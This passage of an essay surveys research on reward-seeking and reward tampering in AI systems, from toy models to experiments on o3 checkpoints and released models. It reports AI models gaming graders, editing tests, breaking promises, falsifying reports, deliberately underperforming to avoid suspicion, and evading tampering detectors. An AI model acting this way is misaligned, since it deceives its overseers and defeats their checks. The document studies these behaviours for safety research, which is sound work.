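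The length of an episode affects how dangerous a reward-seeker is. An agent that expects its reward as soon as it finishes one small task has little time to take control of the process that assigns its reward. If it treats months of work as a single episode, it has much more time and more to gain. A reward-seeker could also be a useful monitor. If it gets its own reward for reporting another copy's misbehaviour, it has little reason to protect that copy, at least while people can still recognise the misbehaviour when they check.

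### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The coin agent could rely on running right because doing so earned reward in every level. But a language model may train on mathematics problems, programming tasks and conversations, each with a different grader. It would need practice to learn a separate trick for each kind of task, whereas working out what the grader rewards and then doing that could help in all of them.

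*Physics of RL* (2026) turns this idea into a toy mathematical model. It sorts each attempt at a task by whether the AI reasons about getting reward. If p is the probability that it does, the expected reward in one environment, meaning one kind of training task, is

p × (reward-seeking skill) + (1 − p) × (local skill).

Reward-seeking skill is the average reward on attempts with such reasoning, and local skill is the average on the rest. All three quantities change during training. Each skill has a "learnability", which sets how fast it can improve. A skill also improves faster the more often the AI uses it. Progress in one environment can carry over to others.

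Suppose p, the probability that the AI seeks reward, is 1%, its reward-seeking skill is 0.6 and its local skill is 0.4. The expected reward is 0.402. Raising local skill by 0.1 would add 0.099, but raising reward-seeking skill by 0.1 would add only 0.001, because the AI rarely uses it. Raising p by ten percentage points would add 0.02. In a single environment, training may therefore improve local skill until it matches reward-seeking skill, at which point the pressure towards reward-seeking disappears. Training can still produce a reward-seeking AI if local skill improves slowly enough. It can also do so if reward-seeking skill improves very fast, even if it starts no higher than local skill.

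Training in more environments can change the result. In one version of the model, reasoning about reward starts with an advantage and carries over well between environments, while local skills hardly carry over. Each new environment adds to the general pressure towards reward-seeking but does little to improve local skills in the others. Above some number of environments, which the essay calls the critical diversity, reward-seeking becomes dominant.

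The critical diversity rises as p, the starting probability of reward-seeking, falls. The boundary is roughly a straight line when both are on logarithmic scales, so dividing p by a fixed factor multiplies the number of environments required by another fixed factor. To use made-up numbers, if 10 environments were enough at a starting probability of 1%, and 100 at 0.01%, then 1,000 would be enough at 0.0001%. This pattern suggests that a very low starting rate of reward-seeking wouldn't rule it out if training were varied enough.

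The essay also reports much the same pattern in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differ in their starting skills and in how similar they are to each other. But these are simulations of the equations, not of trained language models, and the result depends on what carries over between environments. As one reader pointed out, arithmetic is useful in many environments too, and an AI can do arithmetic without thinking about its grader. If the skills that developers want carry over as well as reasoning about reward does, adding environments needn't favour reward-seeking. The equations also assume that practice without reward-seeking never improves attempts with it. Dropping that assumption would make reward-seeking more likely to win, because attempts with it would also benefit from everything the AI learned without it.

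In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduced a more general framework called trait selection decomposition. It starts from the rate of a trait, which is how common a behaviour or pattern of reasoning is in a model, and expresses the training pressures that raise or lower this rate as measurable quantities. The framework predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing power favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

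If a million training attempts are spread over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one environment gets 100,000 practice attempts. If the same million are spread over 10,000 environments, that trick gets only 100, while a strategy that works everywhere can still benefit from all million. Any strategy that works across environments has this advantage, including reading the instructions carefully.

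Van der Weij and colleagues tested the framework on real training pipelines and models, which the toy model's simulations didn't do. An accurate account of how traits spread doesn't settle whether reward-seeking will spread in a given model, because that depends on quantities measured in that model. Apollo Research and OpenAI found signs of reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3, but vigji could not reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3 (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026).

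### From seeking reward to tampering

An agent can seek reward without tampering with the process that produces it. In the comments on *Physics of RL*, a reader imagines a powerful agent whose reward depends on a user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The agent might suggest sensible exercise, force the user to exercise forever, or set its own reward directly and guard the computer that stores it. Forced exercise would raise the reward while every measurement stayed accurate. The toy model counts the agent as a reward-seeker in all three cases if it reasons about wanting reward. A reward-seeker could even behave well in an unfamiliar situation by asking what a good grader would reward.

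In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues argue that training on reward pushes an agent towards whatever gets more of it, and that a sufficiently capable agent would see that it can get more reward by controlling the source than by doing the task. They therefore expect such an agent to generalise to tampering with its reward once it can, even if it never tampered in training.

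The argument is weakest where it moves from training to new situations. If the robot can never reach the photograph during training, a policy that would hang it earns no more reward than one that would leave it alone, so we need another reason to expect tampering. Varied training could provide one if it gives the agent a general aim of getting reward and an accurate idea of where reward comes from. But an agent can also carry its skills into a new situation and use them for something that earns no reward, as the coin agent did.

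The argument that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking agents is stronger if an agent can tamper with its reward during training and tries it. Training then reinforces tampering directly, so the tendency doesn't have to generalise from other behaviour. Developers can penalise the tampering they catch, but that favours both an agent that never tampers and one that tampers only when nobody will notice. The second agent gets more reward if some of its hidden attempts succeed.

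## What do experiments on trained language models show?

Africa and Ting tested whether training reinforces tampering in two language models that grade their own work. In some runs, the models also receive that grade as their reward.

### Models that grade their own work

The two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, have 7 to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. They had to decide whether a film review was positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise a news article in one sentence. Africa and Ting trained them with REINFORCE for 500 rounds under three conditions:

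- In the control condition, the model only answers, and its reward is an outside score of the answer.
- In the "honest" condition, the model answers and then grades its answer between 0 and 1, but its reward is still the outside score.
- In the "self-grade" condition, the model answers and grades in response to the same prompts, but its reward is the grade.

The last two conditions differ only in whether the grade sets the reward. On summaries, grade inflation (the average grade minus the average outside score) was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it didn't. In the self-grade condition, Llama's reward climbed to about 0.95 while its outside score stayed near 0.05. Its outside score in the control condition was about 0.20.

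The 0.55 inflation can't be a response to reward, because the models' grades for their own summaries didn't affect their reward. Africa and Ting attribute it to overconfidence that the models already had, which would mean the models held mistaken beliefs about the quality of their summaries. But some of it may come from the outside score, ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words gets a low ROUGE score, so a model could grade it much higher and still be right by a reader's standard. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation in this condition was near zero or negative.

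The remaining 0.37 shows that reward can push up a signal without improving the fact it is meant to indicate. It doesn't show what the models believed or wanted. REINFORCE strengthens a high grade whatever led the model to write it, so a habit of writing numbers close to 1 would be enough to inflate the grades. Africa and Ting's proof that tampering is the best policy here predicts the outcome correctly, but the models need not have worked out that tampering was best. The poor summaries also don't show that Llama preferred high grades to good work, since a better summary earned no extra reward unless it also led to a higher grade. Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

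Inflation on film reviews was only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that models inflate more on ambiguous tasks because honest work is likely to bring them less reward there. The limit on grades is also a simpler reason to expect a difference. No grade is higher than 1, so a model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can't inflate its average grade by more than 0.20.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

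A model whose goal is good code and one whose goal is a high score will write the same code whenever the grader rewards good code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes them by changing a model's beliefs about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes. In the warehouse, this would mean convincing the robot that the reward program now checks for blue boxes while the manager still wants parcels, then seeing which it delivers.

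An experiment can describe the grader's preferences in the prompt, but the model may not believe the description, or may recognise the situation as a test. When the grader's preference in a prompt conflicted with the user's, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the way the user wanted. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

Højmark and colleagues instead trained models further on invented documents written as if a claim were true. For each claim, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, including company memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents describe what somebody prefers but never how an AI system behaves, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them.

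The preferences concern Python coding style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a shorter form called a comprehension. Neither option is more correct, so a model has no independent reason to switch. Højmark and colleagues wrote documents about four authorities: the grader, the people who use coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership (representing the developer), and a fictional European Union law that they expected to matter least.

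Teaching a model one authority's preference didn't work. In early trials, models changed their style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must endorse the law. Similarly, a model whose only goal is to please users might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

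The final method therefore trains two copies of the same model in which the grader's and users' preferences conflict. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learns the reverse. The gap in the grader's favour is a − b, where a is the share of the first copy's programs that use comprehensions and b is the same share for the second copy. The gap is negative if the model follows users and zero if it has a fixed habit.

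Percentages can hide a change when a behaviour is already very common or very rare. If a model uses comprehensions in 95% of its programs, no new belief can raise that by more than 5 points. Højmark and colleagues therefore also report the gap in log-odds:

log-odds gap = log(a / (1 − a)) − log(b / (1 − b)).

On this scale, multiplying the odds of a behaviour by a fixed factor always counts as the same change.

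### Testing the method on models with known aims

Nobody knows in advance what an ordinary model aims at, so Højmark and colleagues first made three models whose aims they knew. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measured gaps for each version favoured the authority it was trained to please. For example, the grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 points favouring the grader over users.

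The results for the user-pleasing version were less clear. On three of the four sets of tasks, it slightly favoured the grader over users on average. Højmark and colleagues think that this version had learned its aim less firmly than the others, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. It still favoured users more than the original model did. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing versions of a model than for determining the aim of any one version.

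A more independent test used two models, gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research had trained to hack their rewards. Their reward came from unit tests, small programs that check code, and both models learned to edit the test files. The invented documents never mentioned this trick, but both models became more sensitive to the Python style the grader supposedly preferred. Averaged over the three opposing authorities, the gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The smaller rise fits Redwood's impression that the training had affected Kimi less.

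The models seem to have learned something more general about satisfying graders, since learning only to edit test files would not explain why they write more comprehensions.

### Promises and graders in o3

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies saved at different points in training. All four were saved during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities and had no safety training. They therefore show the effects of this kind of training on o3 before OpenAI tried to correct them, not how the released model behaves.

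Each checkpoint required 36 fine-tuned copies, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour over each other authority grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short programming tasks but smaller and mixed on two of the other main sets.

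In another experiment, the model had a programming task that it could complete only with a particular tool. To get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
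|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one, so the gap in log-odds grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second test, in which the model can falsify a company's regulatory reports to avoid a penalty, showed the same pattern.

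The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so documents describing a grader that wanted the task finished changed little. Documents describing a grader that wanted honesty led it to keep its promise in 91% of cases, even though it had also read that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The same sensitivity can make a model honest or dishonest, depending on which behavior it predicts the grader will reward. A developer who saw only the honest copy might conclude that the model valued honesty.

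### A false belief or a goal?

The copies held false beliefs that the researchers had given them. These beliefs were about the grader's rules, not about whether a promise had been kept or a task completed. The experiment measures how a model uses a false belief about those rules.

The two copies start out identical and differ only in what they have learned about the authorities. A fixed habit of breaking promises would appear equally in both, so it can't explain the gap.

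It is harder to rule out that the model wants to do what people intend and treats the grader as its best guide to that. In one published example, the late checkpoint recalls the leadership's view that breaking a commitment is always a failure. It concludes that an honest answer would fail the grader's tests, decides to make a promise and break it, and calls this "explicit deception". This looks like a signal-directed goal, since the model acts against what it knows its developers want. In another example, the checkpoint recalls that the grader likes single quotation marks but not that the leadership prefers double ones, so it may have been following the only preference it remembered. Højmark and colleagues chose both examples by hand, and the gap is an average that could include cases of both kinds.

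Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations for the growing gap, including that later checkpoints absorb the documents better or reason for longer and so have more chances to remember them, but none adequately accounted for it. The result is still limited because it comes from one training run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. Fine-tuning might also change a model in ways other than the intended belief. To check for random variation, they retrained one setting five times. The comprehension rate ranged only from 82% to 86%, but the five sets of documents overlapped heavily.

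When a model shows no gap, the result is also hard to interpret. The model may not care about the grader, or the documents may have failed to change its beliefs in a way that affects its work. Either could explain vigji's failure to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3.

Finally, the method doesn't distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training. Both would side with the grader while it has power over them, but they could behave differently once it no longer does.

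### Reasoning about graders

Before these experiments, the main evidence came from what models wrote while working on a problem. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the written reasoning of checkpoints from the same o3 training run. They define metagaming in a language model as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario.

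For example, the instructions for one task prohibited the late checkpoint from using code for its calculations. The checkpoint considered using code secretly, but decided to obey because whoever was monitoring the conversation would see it. In an impossible programming task, it considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround.

Such reasoning became more common during training, in tests of both alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and engineering skill. A narrower kind, in which the model writes that it seems to be in an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on the alignment tests, although OpenAI hadn't trained the model on such tests. In the test with falsified reports, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend.

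A model can metagame while being wrong about its grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model may correctly recognise an alignment test and still conclude that it should follow every instruction to pass, including the dangerous ones it is supposed to refuse. That would be a false belief about how the signal works. A reward-seeking model with this belief would fail the test while trying to pass it, so a bad score doesn't show that a model is indifferent to its grader.

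Reasoning about a grader also doesn't always change what a model does. In one test, the model fills in a private survey that will decide which new powers it gets, then has to give a copy to a safety board. During training, the model considered more and more possibilities for what the test might reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended up about where it started. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that metagaming is not harmful in itself, and that it is often impossible to tell from the text what role it played in a particular action.

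Later training, which included safety training, had uneven effects. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% in the impossible programming task, but from 54.9% to 2.7% in the test with falsified reports, where misaligned actions also fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have become more honest in that test, or it may have stopped writing such thoughts down. In a third test, where the model learns that a high score will block its deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions, such as deliberately scoring badly, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

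Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. In a sample of ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI's reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns, counting only metagaming that the model wrote down.

### An odd number or an even one

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reduces the question to a choice between two kinds of number. The model is prompted to give one kind, but a hint in a field labelled as the reward favours the other, and the experiment measures how often the model follows the hint. Højmark and colleagues give an example from the same family of checkpoints, in which a model was asked for an odd number, noticed a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4.

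The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3 did. It responded to field names such as "score" and "grade", and did so more as training went on. It didn't follow the hint when the field had a name like "cost" or "loss", which suggests that it wasn't simply copying a conspicuous number. It even followed a hint written in Brainfuck, a nearly unreadable programming language, after decoding it by reasoning alone.

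The model might also have misunderstood what the user wanted. To test this, the researchers added statements that following the hint would be misaligned and that they didn't want the model to do this. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint, even when the prompt made it almost certain that someone would check the answer, or stated that a person would read the model's reasoning if it broke the instructions. In some of those cases, it concluded that the threat was a bluff because there would be too much data for anyone to review.

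These variants make ordinary misunderstanding less likely and suggest that the model's goal was the signal itself. But the post doesn't show that the model received reward for following the hint, so the model may also have been wrong about what following it would bring. Its belief that the review was a bluff could have been an honest guess or a result of wanting the reward.

In the comments on the post, a reader argues that only a model that wants reward in the current episode would fall for something so simple, because a schemer, or a model that wanted lasting influence, would avoid revealing itself. On this view, the toy environment works somewhat like the honest test that Mallen proposed. One of the researchers replies that the checkpoint had received no safety training, so it had no reason to think that such behaviour would have bad consequences for it. Even a model with long-term aims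 might correctly expect that nobody would retrain it heavily over a wrong number. The researcher concludes that they can't tell which kind of reward-seeker the checkpoint is.

### Models that people can use

The o3 checkpoints were never released, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested released models in eight settings where an unintended action scores well. Every model exploited the scoring at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

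In one setting, the model has to summarise several articles, but the file for one of them is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, found that it checked only the format of each answer, and invented a summary of the missing article. It had seen that the file was empty, so it wasn't mistaken about whether the article was there. It may have been aiming for the score, or it may have interpreted the task as filling in every answer.

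In another setting, a model answers a multiple-choice question after being told which answer the grader will give the most points. That answer is wrong. A model that picks it may be choosing points over accuracy, or it may be making a belief error by taking the points as evidence that the answer is right, much as other models trusted a faulty calculator. A companion test avoids this ambiguity by having the model choose between a misaligned action that brings high reward and an aligned action that doesn't, so there is no factual answer to get wrong.

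Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models, each before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning. In every pair, the later model exploited the scoring more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. Some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat, so part of the increase may reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness to cheat.

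Newer models cheat in more elaborate ways. Højmark and colleagues cite a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by the evaluation organisation METR. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests, and METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, which describes a case where the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model evidently had an accurate picture of what it was doing, and it wasn't simply maximising its score, since it gave up some of that score to avoid suspicion.

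### Evidence from inside the models

A model can take its grader into account without writing about it, so Anthropic has also looked at internal activity. Højmark and colleagues summarise the results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.8, for which the company sampled episodes from the model's reinforcement learning. A monitor that reads internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of them, even where neither the prompt nor anything the model wrote mentioned grading.

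Anthropic trained simple classifiers on Claude Fable 5's internal activity and found that the model represents easily exploited environments differently from ones that are hard to exploit. The difference grew during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic altered the activity to suppress the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training, so the representation had been helping it earn reward.

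This still doesn't show that the model wanted reward. A person sitting an exam would do worse if they couldn't think about what the examiner is asking for, whether they care about the subject or only about the mark. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of their work, likewise describes Anthropic's findings as evidence of awareness of graders, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

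### Is this just reading the question?

A critic of the metagaming research argues that much of what it describes is ordinary interpretation. A language model receives only text, so it always has to infer who wrote it and what they wanted. Suppose two people send it the same programming task. One wants it to do the work without thinking about assessment, and the other wants it to consider carefully what would count as a good result. Thinking about grading would be metagaming in the first case but conscientious work in the second. To tell which case it is in, the model has to think about the person who wrote the task, who, like the grader, is outside the scenario the task describes.

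The critic's main example is a transcript that Schoen and Nitishinskaya published. The late o3 checkpoint is given a test question and asked whether the text is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The checkpoint tries to recall which dataset this comes from and what its authors would have counted as correct. The critic found the question just as unclear and settled it the same way, by looking up the paper.

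One of the researchers replied that this transcript isn't typical and that they included it to show how tangled such reasoning can be. In clearer cases, a model deciding whether to cheat brings up a monitor that nobody has mentioned. The researcher also pointed out that the original post didn't call metagaming misaligned, and agreed that the concept is loose and needs improvement.

The criticism is persuasive about the counts of metagaming, which depend on a judgment about what is outside the story, but less so about the experiments that change a model's beliefs or instructions. In the toy environment, the researchers stated outright that they didn't want the model to follow the hint, so it had little left to interpret. A checkpoint that recalls its developers' demand for honesty and still breaks its promise hasn't misread their wishes. Interpretation could still play some part, because a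 model might reasonably take an artificial-looking coding test to be an exercise in satisfying the grader.

The critic accepts that models adapt to what they think a grader wants, but doubts that they always do. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR often caught cheating, discusses software design sensibly in the critic's own work with it and doesn't look for an answer key. The critic suggests that models pursue a score when a task looks like a graded exercise and mostly behave as people want otherwise. The researcher answered that other people regularly see models cheat on everyday programming. Højmark and colleagues also say that reward-seeking can vary with context, and they limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

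The critic also distinguishes flexible pursuit of reward from reflexes that past reward trained, a distinction close to the one between the image-seeking robot and the habit-driven one. Claude Fable 5, for instance, has turns of phrase that a grader probably once rewarded. A user can explain that they are annoying, and the model will agree and then use them again. If it were using them to please the user, or a grader that took the user's reaction into account, the explanation should have stopped it. The late o3 checkpoint, by contrast, did respond to new information when its promise-breaking fell to 9%. A model can have both kinds of behaviour, so evidence of one doesn't rule out the other.

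## Can an agent be built to care about the fact and not the signal?

Training on a grader's scores can teach a model to pursue the scores, so researchers have looked for designs that tie an agent's goal to something else. *Environmental goals*, an Arbital article on AI alignment, describes the aim as an agent that uses new abilities to achieve the intended result more effectively and ignores any new shortcuts to the signal.

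### Utility over a model of the world

Hibbard, who objected to the knowledge-seeking agent, proposed that an agent first learn a model of its environment from its actions and observations. It would then compute utility from the state of that model instead of from its latest observation. For the warehouse robot, utility could be the probability, under its model, that a parcel is on the shelf. A good model predicts that hanging the photograph will change the image but leave the shelf empty, so the robot gains nothing by hanging it.

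Hibbard took the idea from how he thinks about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness by that belief. Watching a film on television changes what he sees but not what he believes about them.

His example has three yes-or-no variables that follow a repeating pattern, except that 1% of the time one of them takes the wrong value. The agent observes two of the variables and gets utility for correctly guessing the third. It can also overwrite both observations with anything it likes, using a delusion box like Ring and Orseau's. Overwriting them doesn't make its guesses correct, and it hides the breaks in the pattern. An agent that keeps watching can always guess correctly, but one that has overwritten its observations for 100 steps would be right only about 66% of the time, so the agent doesn't use the box. In a fully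 predictable world it would lose this reason to avoid the box, because once it had learned the pattern it would no longer need to watch.

The design is harder to apply when nobody can write the model in advance, because the designer then has to define "parcel" before the agent has learned anything. Hibbard suggests supplying descriptions, pictures or recordings that the agent matches to structures in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. A wrong match could be worse, because the closest match to pictures of parcels might be the part of the model that represents parcel images, and the robot would again pursue the photograph.

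Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, add that designers may be unable to read a neural network's internal states, which makes it very hard to write a utility function over them. They propose that the agent instead learn the utility function, using reward as evidence. They prove that this isn't enough, because an agent that simply maximises expected utility under this scheme ranks its actions exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser does.

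They therefore add a constraint. For each state it might reach, the agent predicts both the reward it will actually receive and the reward it should receive given its current beliefs about what the designer values. It may take an action only if the two predictions agree.

Suppose the robot thinks the designer is equally likely to want parcels on the upper or the lower shelf. If it puts one on the upper shelf, both predictions give a 50% chance of reward, so the constraint lets it do so and learn from the result. If it hangs the photograph, it is certain to receive a reward, but it believes the designer places no value on an empty shelf. The two predictions differ, so the constraint forbids hanging the photograph. It would also forbid Cohen's agent from testing the card, as long as the agent gives some weight to the hypothesis that the number on the box matters. Everitt and Hutter compare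 tampering to looking for milk in a fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

The proof covers only one action followed by one reward, and it does not show how to build two predictions that agree whenever the signal is accurate. It also assumes that the reward is accurate unless the agent itself interferes, so the robot may learn the wrong utility function if a thief hangs the photograph.

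### Rewards for histories and beliefs

Everitt and colleagues consider reward programs that use the agent's whole history of actions and observations, not just the latest image. Such a program could withhold reward from a robot that had ever reached for the photograph. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, a history-based reward can avoid the tampering problem by rewarding only that policy. In the grid world with fake diamonds, this means rewarding only one step up, one step right and then standing still. But a designer who knew the right steps could program them directly. A useful reward program would have to distinguish genuine deliveries it had never seen before from fakes.

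The agent's belief state is a more convenient input, since it already summarises the history. Under a belief-based reward, the robot's reward might be the probability it assigns to a parcel being on the shelf. Suppose that probability is 2% and the robot then hangs the photograph. The robot knows the new image is worthless as evidence, so the probability and the reward both stay at 2%. This design uses the robot's knowledge of what it has just done, which a program looking at the image lacks.

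This approach doesn't correct honest mistakes. If someone else hangs the photograph, the robot that allows for a stuck camera puts the probability that a parcel is there at about 0.89, so it would collect that much reward for an empty shelf.

The belief state also has to represent the parcel. Training a network to predict its next observations encourages it to track the real shelf only if the shelf will sometimes affect those observations. In the grid world it does, because the agent can remove the fake diamonds and see clearly again. In the warehouse it does if the gripper sometimes touches the shelf. If the photograph stayed up forever and nothing touched the shelf, the network could predict every image perfectly without representing the parcel.

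A robot rewarded for its beliefs might also find it easier to change them than to move a parcel. Suppose it can edit its model so that it treats every image as live, and then hang the photograph. It would then assign a probability near 1 to a parcel being on the shelf, and the program would give it full reward. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by having the robot judge the plan with its current model. That model predicts that the shelf will be empty and that the robot will believe otherwise, so the plan gets no reward.

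### Judging plans by the present reward program

The same idea can protect the reward program. Everitt and colleagues trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing agents that could rewrite all of their own code. Such an agent needs some way to score a future in which its reward program is different. There are two ways to add up the reward:

- An ordinary agent uses the sum, over later steps t, of R(state at t; the program running at t).
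- Schmidhuber's agent uses the sum, over later steps t, of R(state at t; the program running now).

Suppose the robot considers editing its program to give every image a score of 1. The present program would give 0 to the resulting images of an empty shelf, so the edit gains nothing. But the present program rewards an image of a parcel, so this rule alone doesn't stop the robot from hanging the photograph. The table gives the score per step once each plan is complete, assuming the robot is certain of what it has done and the shelf stays empty unless the robot delivers a parcel.

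| What the robot uses to score a plan | Deliver a parcel | Hang the photograph | Edit the program to pay 1 for anything | Edit its model to trust all images, then hang the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image and the later program | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The image and the present program | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Its later beliefs and the later program | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Its present model and the present program | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

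The bottom row is what the designer wants, provided the program can find "parcel" in the robot's beliefs and read it correctly. If the program misreads some belief states, the robot can gain by getting into them.

Judging plans by the current program also creates a problem when that program is wrong and the designer wants to replace it. In one version of Everitt and colleagues' world of rocks and diamonds, the initial program rewards rocks, and passing a user tile corrects it to reward diamonds. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the tile. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no motive to do this if it plans as though the current program will always guide it. But such an agent may be badly prepared for the change. For example, it might fill every shelf with parcels the day before the designer switches it to crates, leaving no room for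 them.

These guarantees assume that the reward program is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other robots could read the program and would cooperate only with robots whose programs they liked, a robot could have a reason to edit its own.

### Approval for an action the agent didn't take

Decoupled feedback changes how an agent learns rather than how it plans. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that draws two actions independently from the same policy at every step. The agent carries out one and asks a supervisor to score the other, and only that score changes the policy.

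Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for delivering a parcel and 0 for hanging the photograph, but hanging it also adds 10 to whatever score comes back. In ordinary learning, the robot gets feedback on the action it takes, so it receives 1 for a delivery and 10 for the photograph. With decoupled feedback and a policy that chooses each action half the time, hanging the photograph adds an average of 5 to the score, whichever action the robot asks about. The average score is then 6 for a delivery and 5 for the photograph, so the robot learns to prefer deliveries.

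The proof works only if tampering adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't cover a robot that can raise only the score for hanging photographs. If tampering permanently replaced every score with the same number, the robot would have nothing left to learn from. The supervisor has to know which actions are useful in the long run, but doesn't have to recognise tampering.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, and the agent can push or throw them.

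| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, approval of a separate action | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
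| Reinforcement learning on true rewards that bypass the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks and still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so the decoupled policy gradient agent disturbed them no more often than chance collisions would explain. Much of the improvement came from using approval, before any decoupling. That approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, which nobody would have for a real task.

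The detector caught every episode with tampering when Uesato and colleagues tried it on an agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

Farquhar and colleagues also use approval in MONA, which trains an agent to maximize only its next reward and adds to that reward a supervisor's estimate of how useful each action will be later. This estimate must not depend on what the action led to. Otherwise, a supervisor who saw high reward after the agent blocked the camera might approve of blocking it. In one of their tests, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then the code to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were trivial to pass, and MONA did not.

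MONA would stop the robot from learning to spend three unrewarded steps fetching a photograph, because the later reward wouldn't count towards those steps. It wouldn't stop the robot from using a photograph within reach, since one action would bring an immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues also accept that the agent won't learn excellent strategies that its supervisors fail to understand.

Heath (2026) examined the effects of imperfect approval in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the released results for the camera-blocking world, ordinary training led to tampering in 91.5% of cases. With perfect approval, the agent never tampered and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then trained classifiers to supply the approval. In the best run, the agent never tampered but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. These runs had at most about 3,000 training steps, compared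 with about a million in the original, so the agents may have needed more training. The lack of tampering is also weak evidence that learned approval prevents it, because the agent rarely accomplished anything.

### Getting a model to report what it knows

If people could ask the robot whether a parcel is on the shelf and rely on its answer, supervisors could give better approval and designers could use belief-based rewards more easily. Christiano, Cotra and Xu called the problem of getting such reliable answers "eliciting latent knowledge". The knowledge is latent because it concerns facts people can't observe directly.

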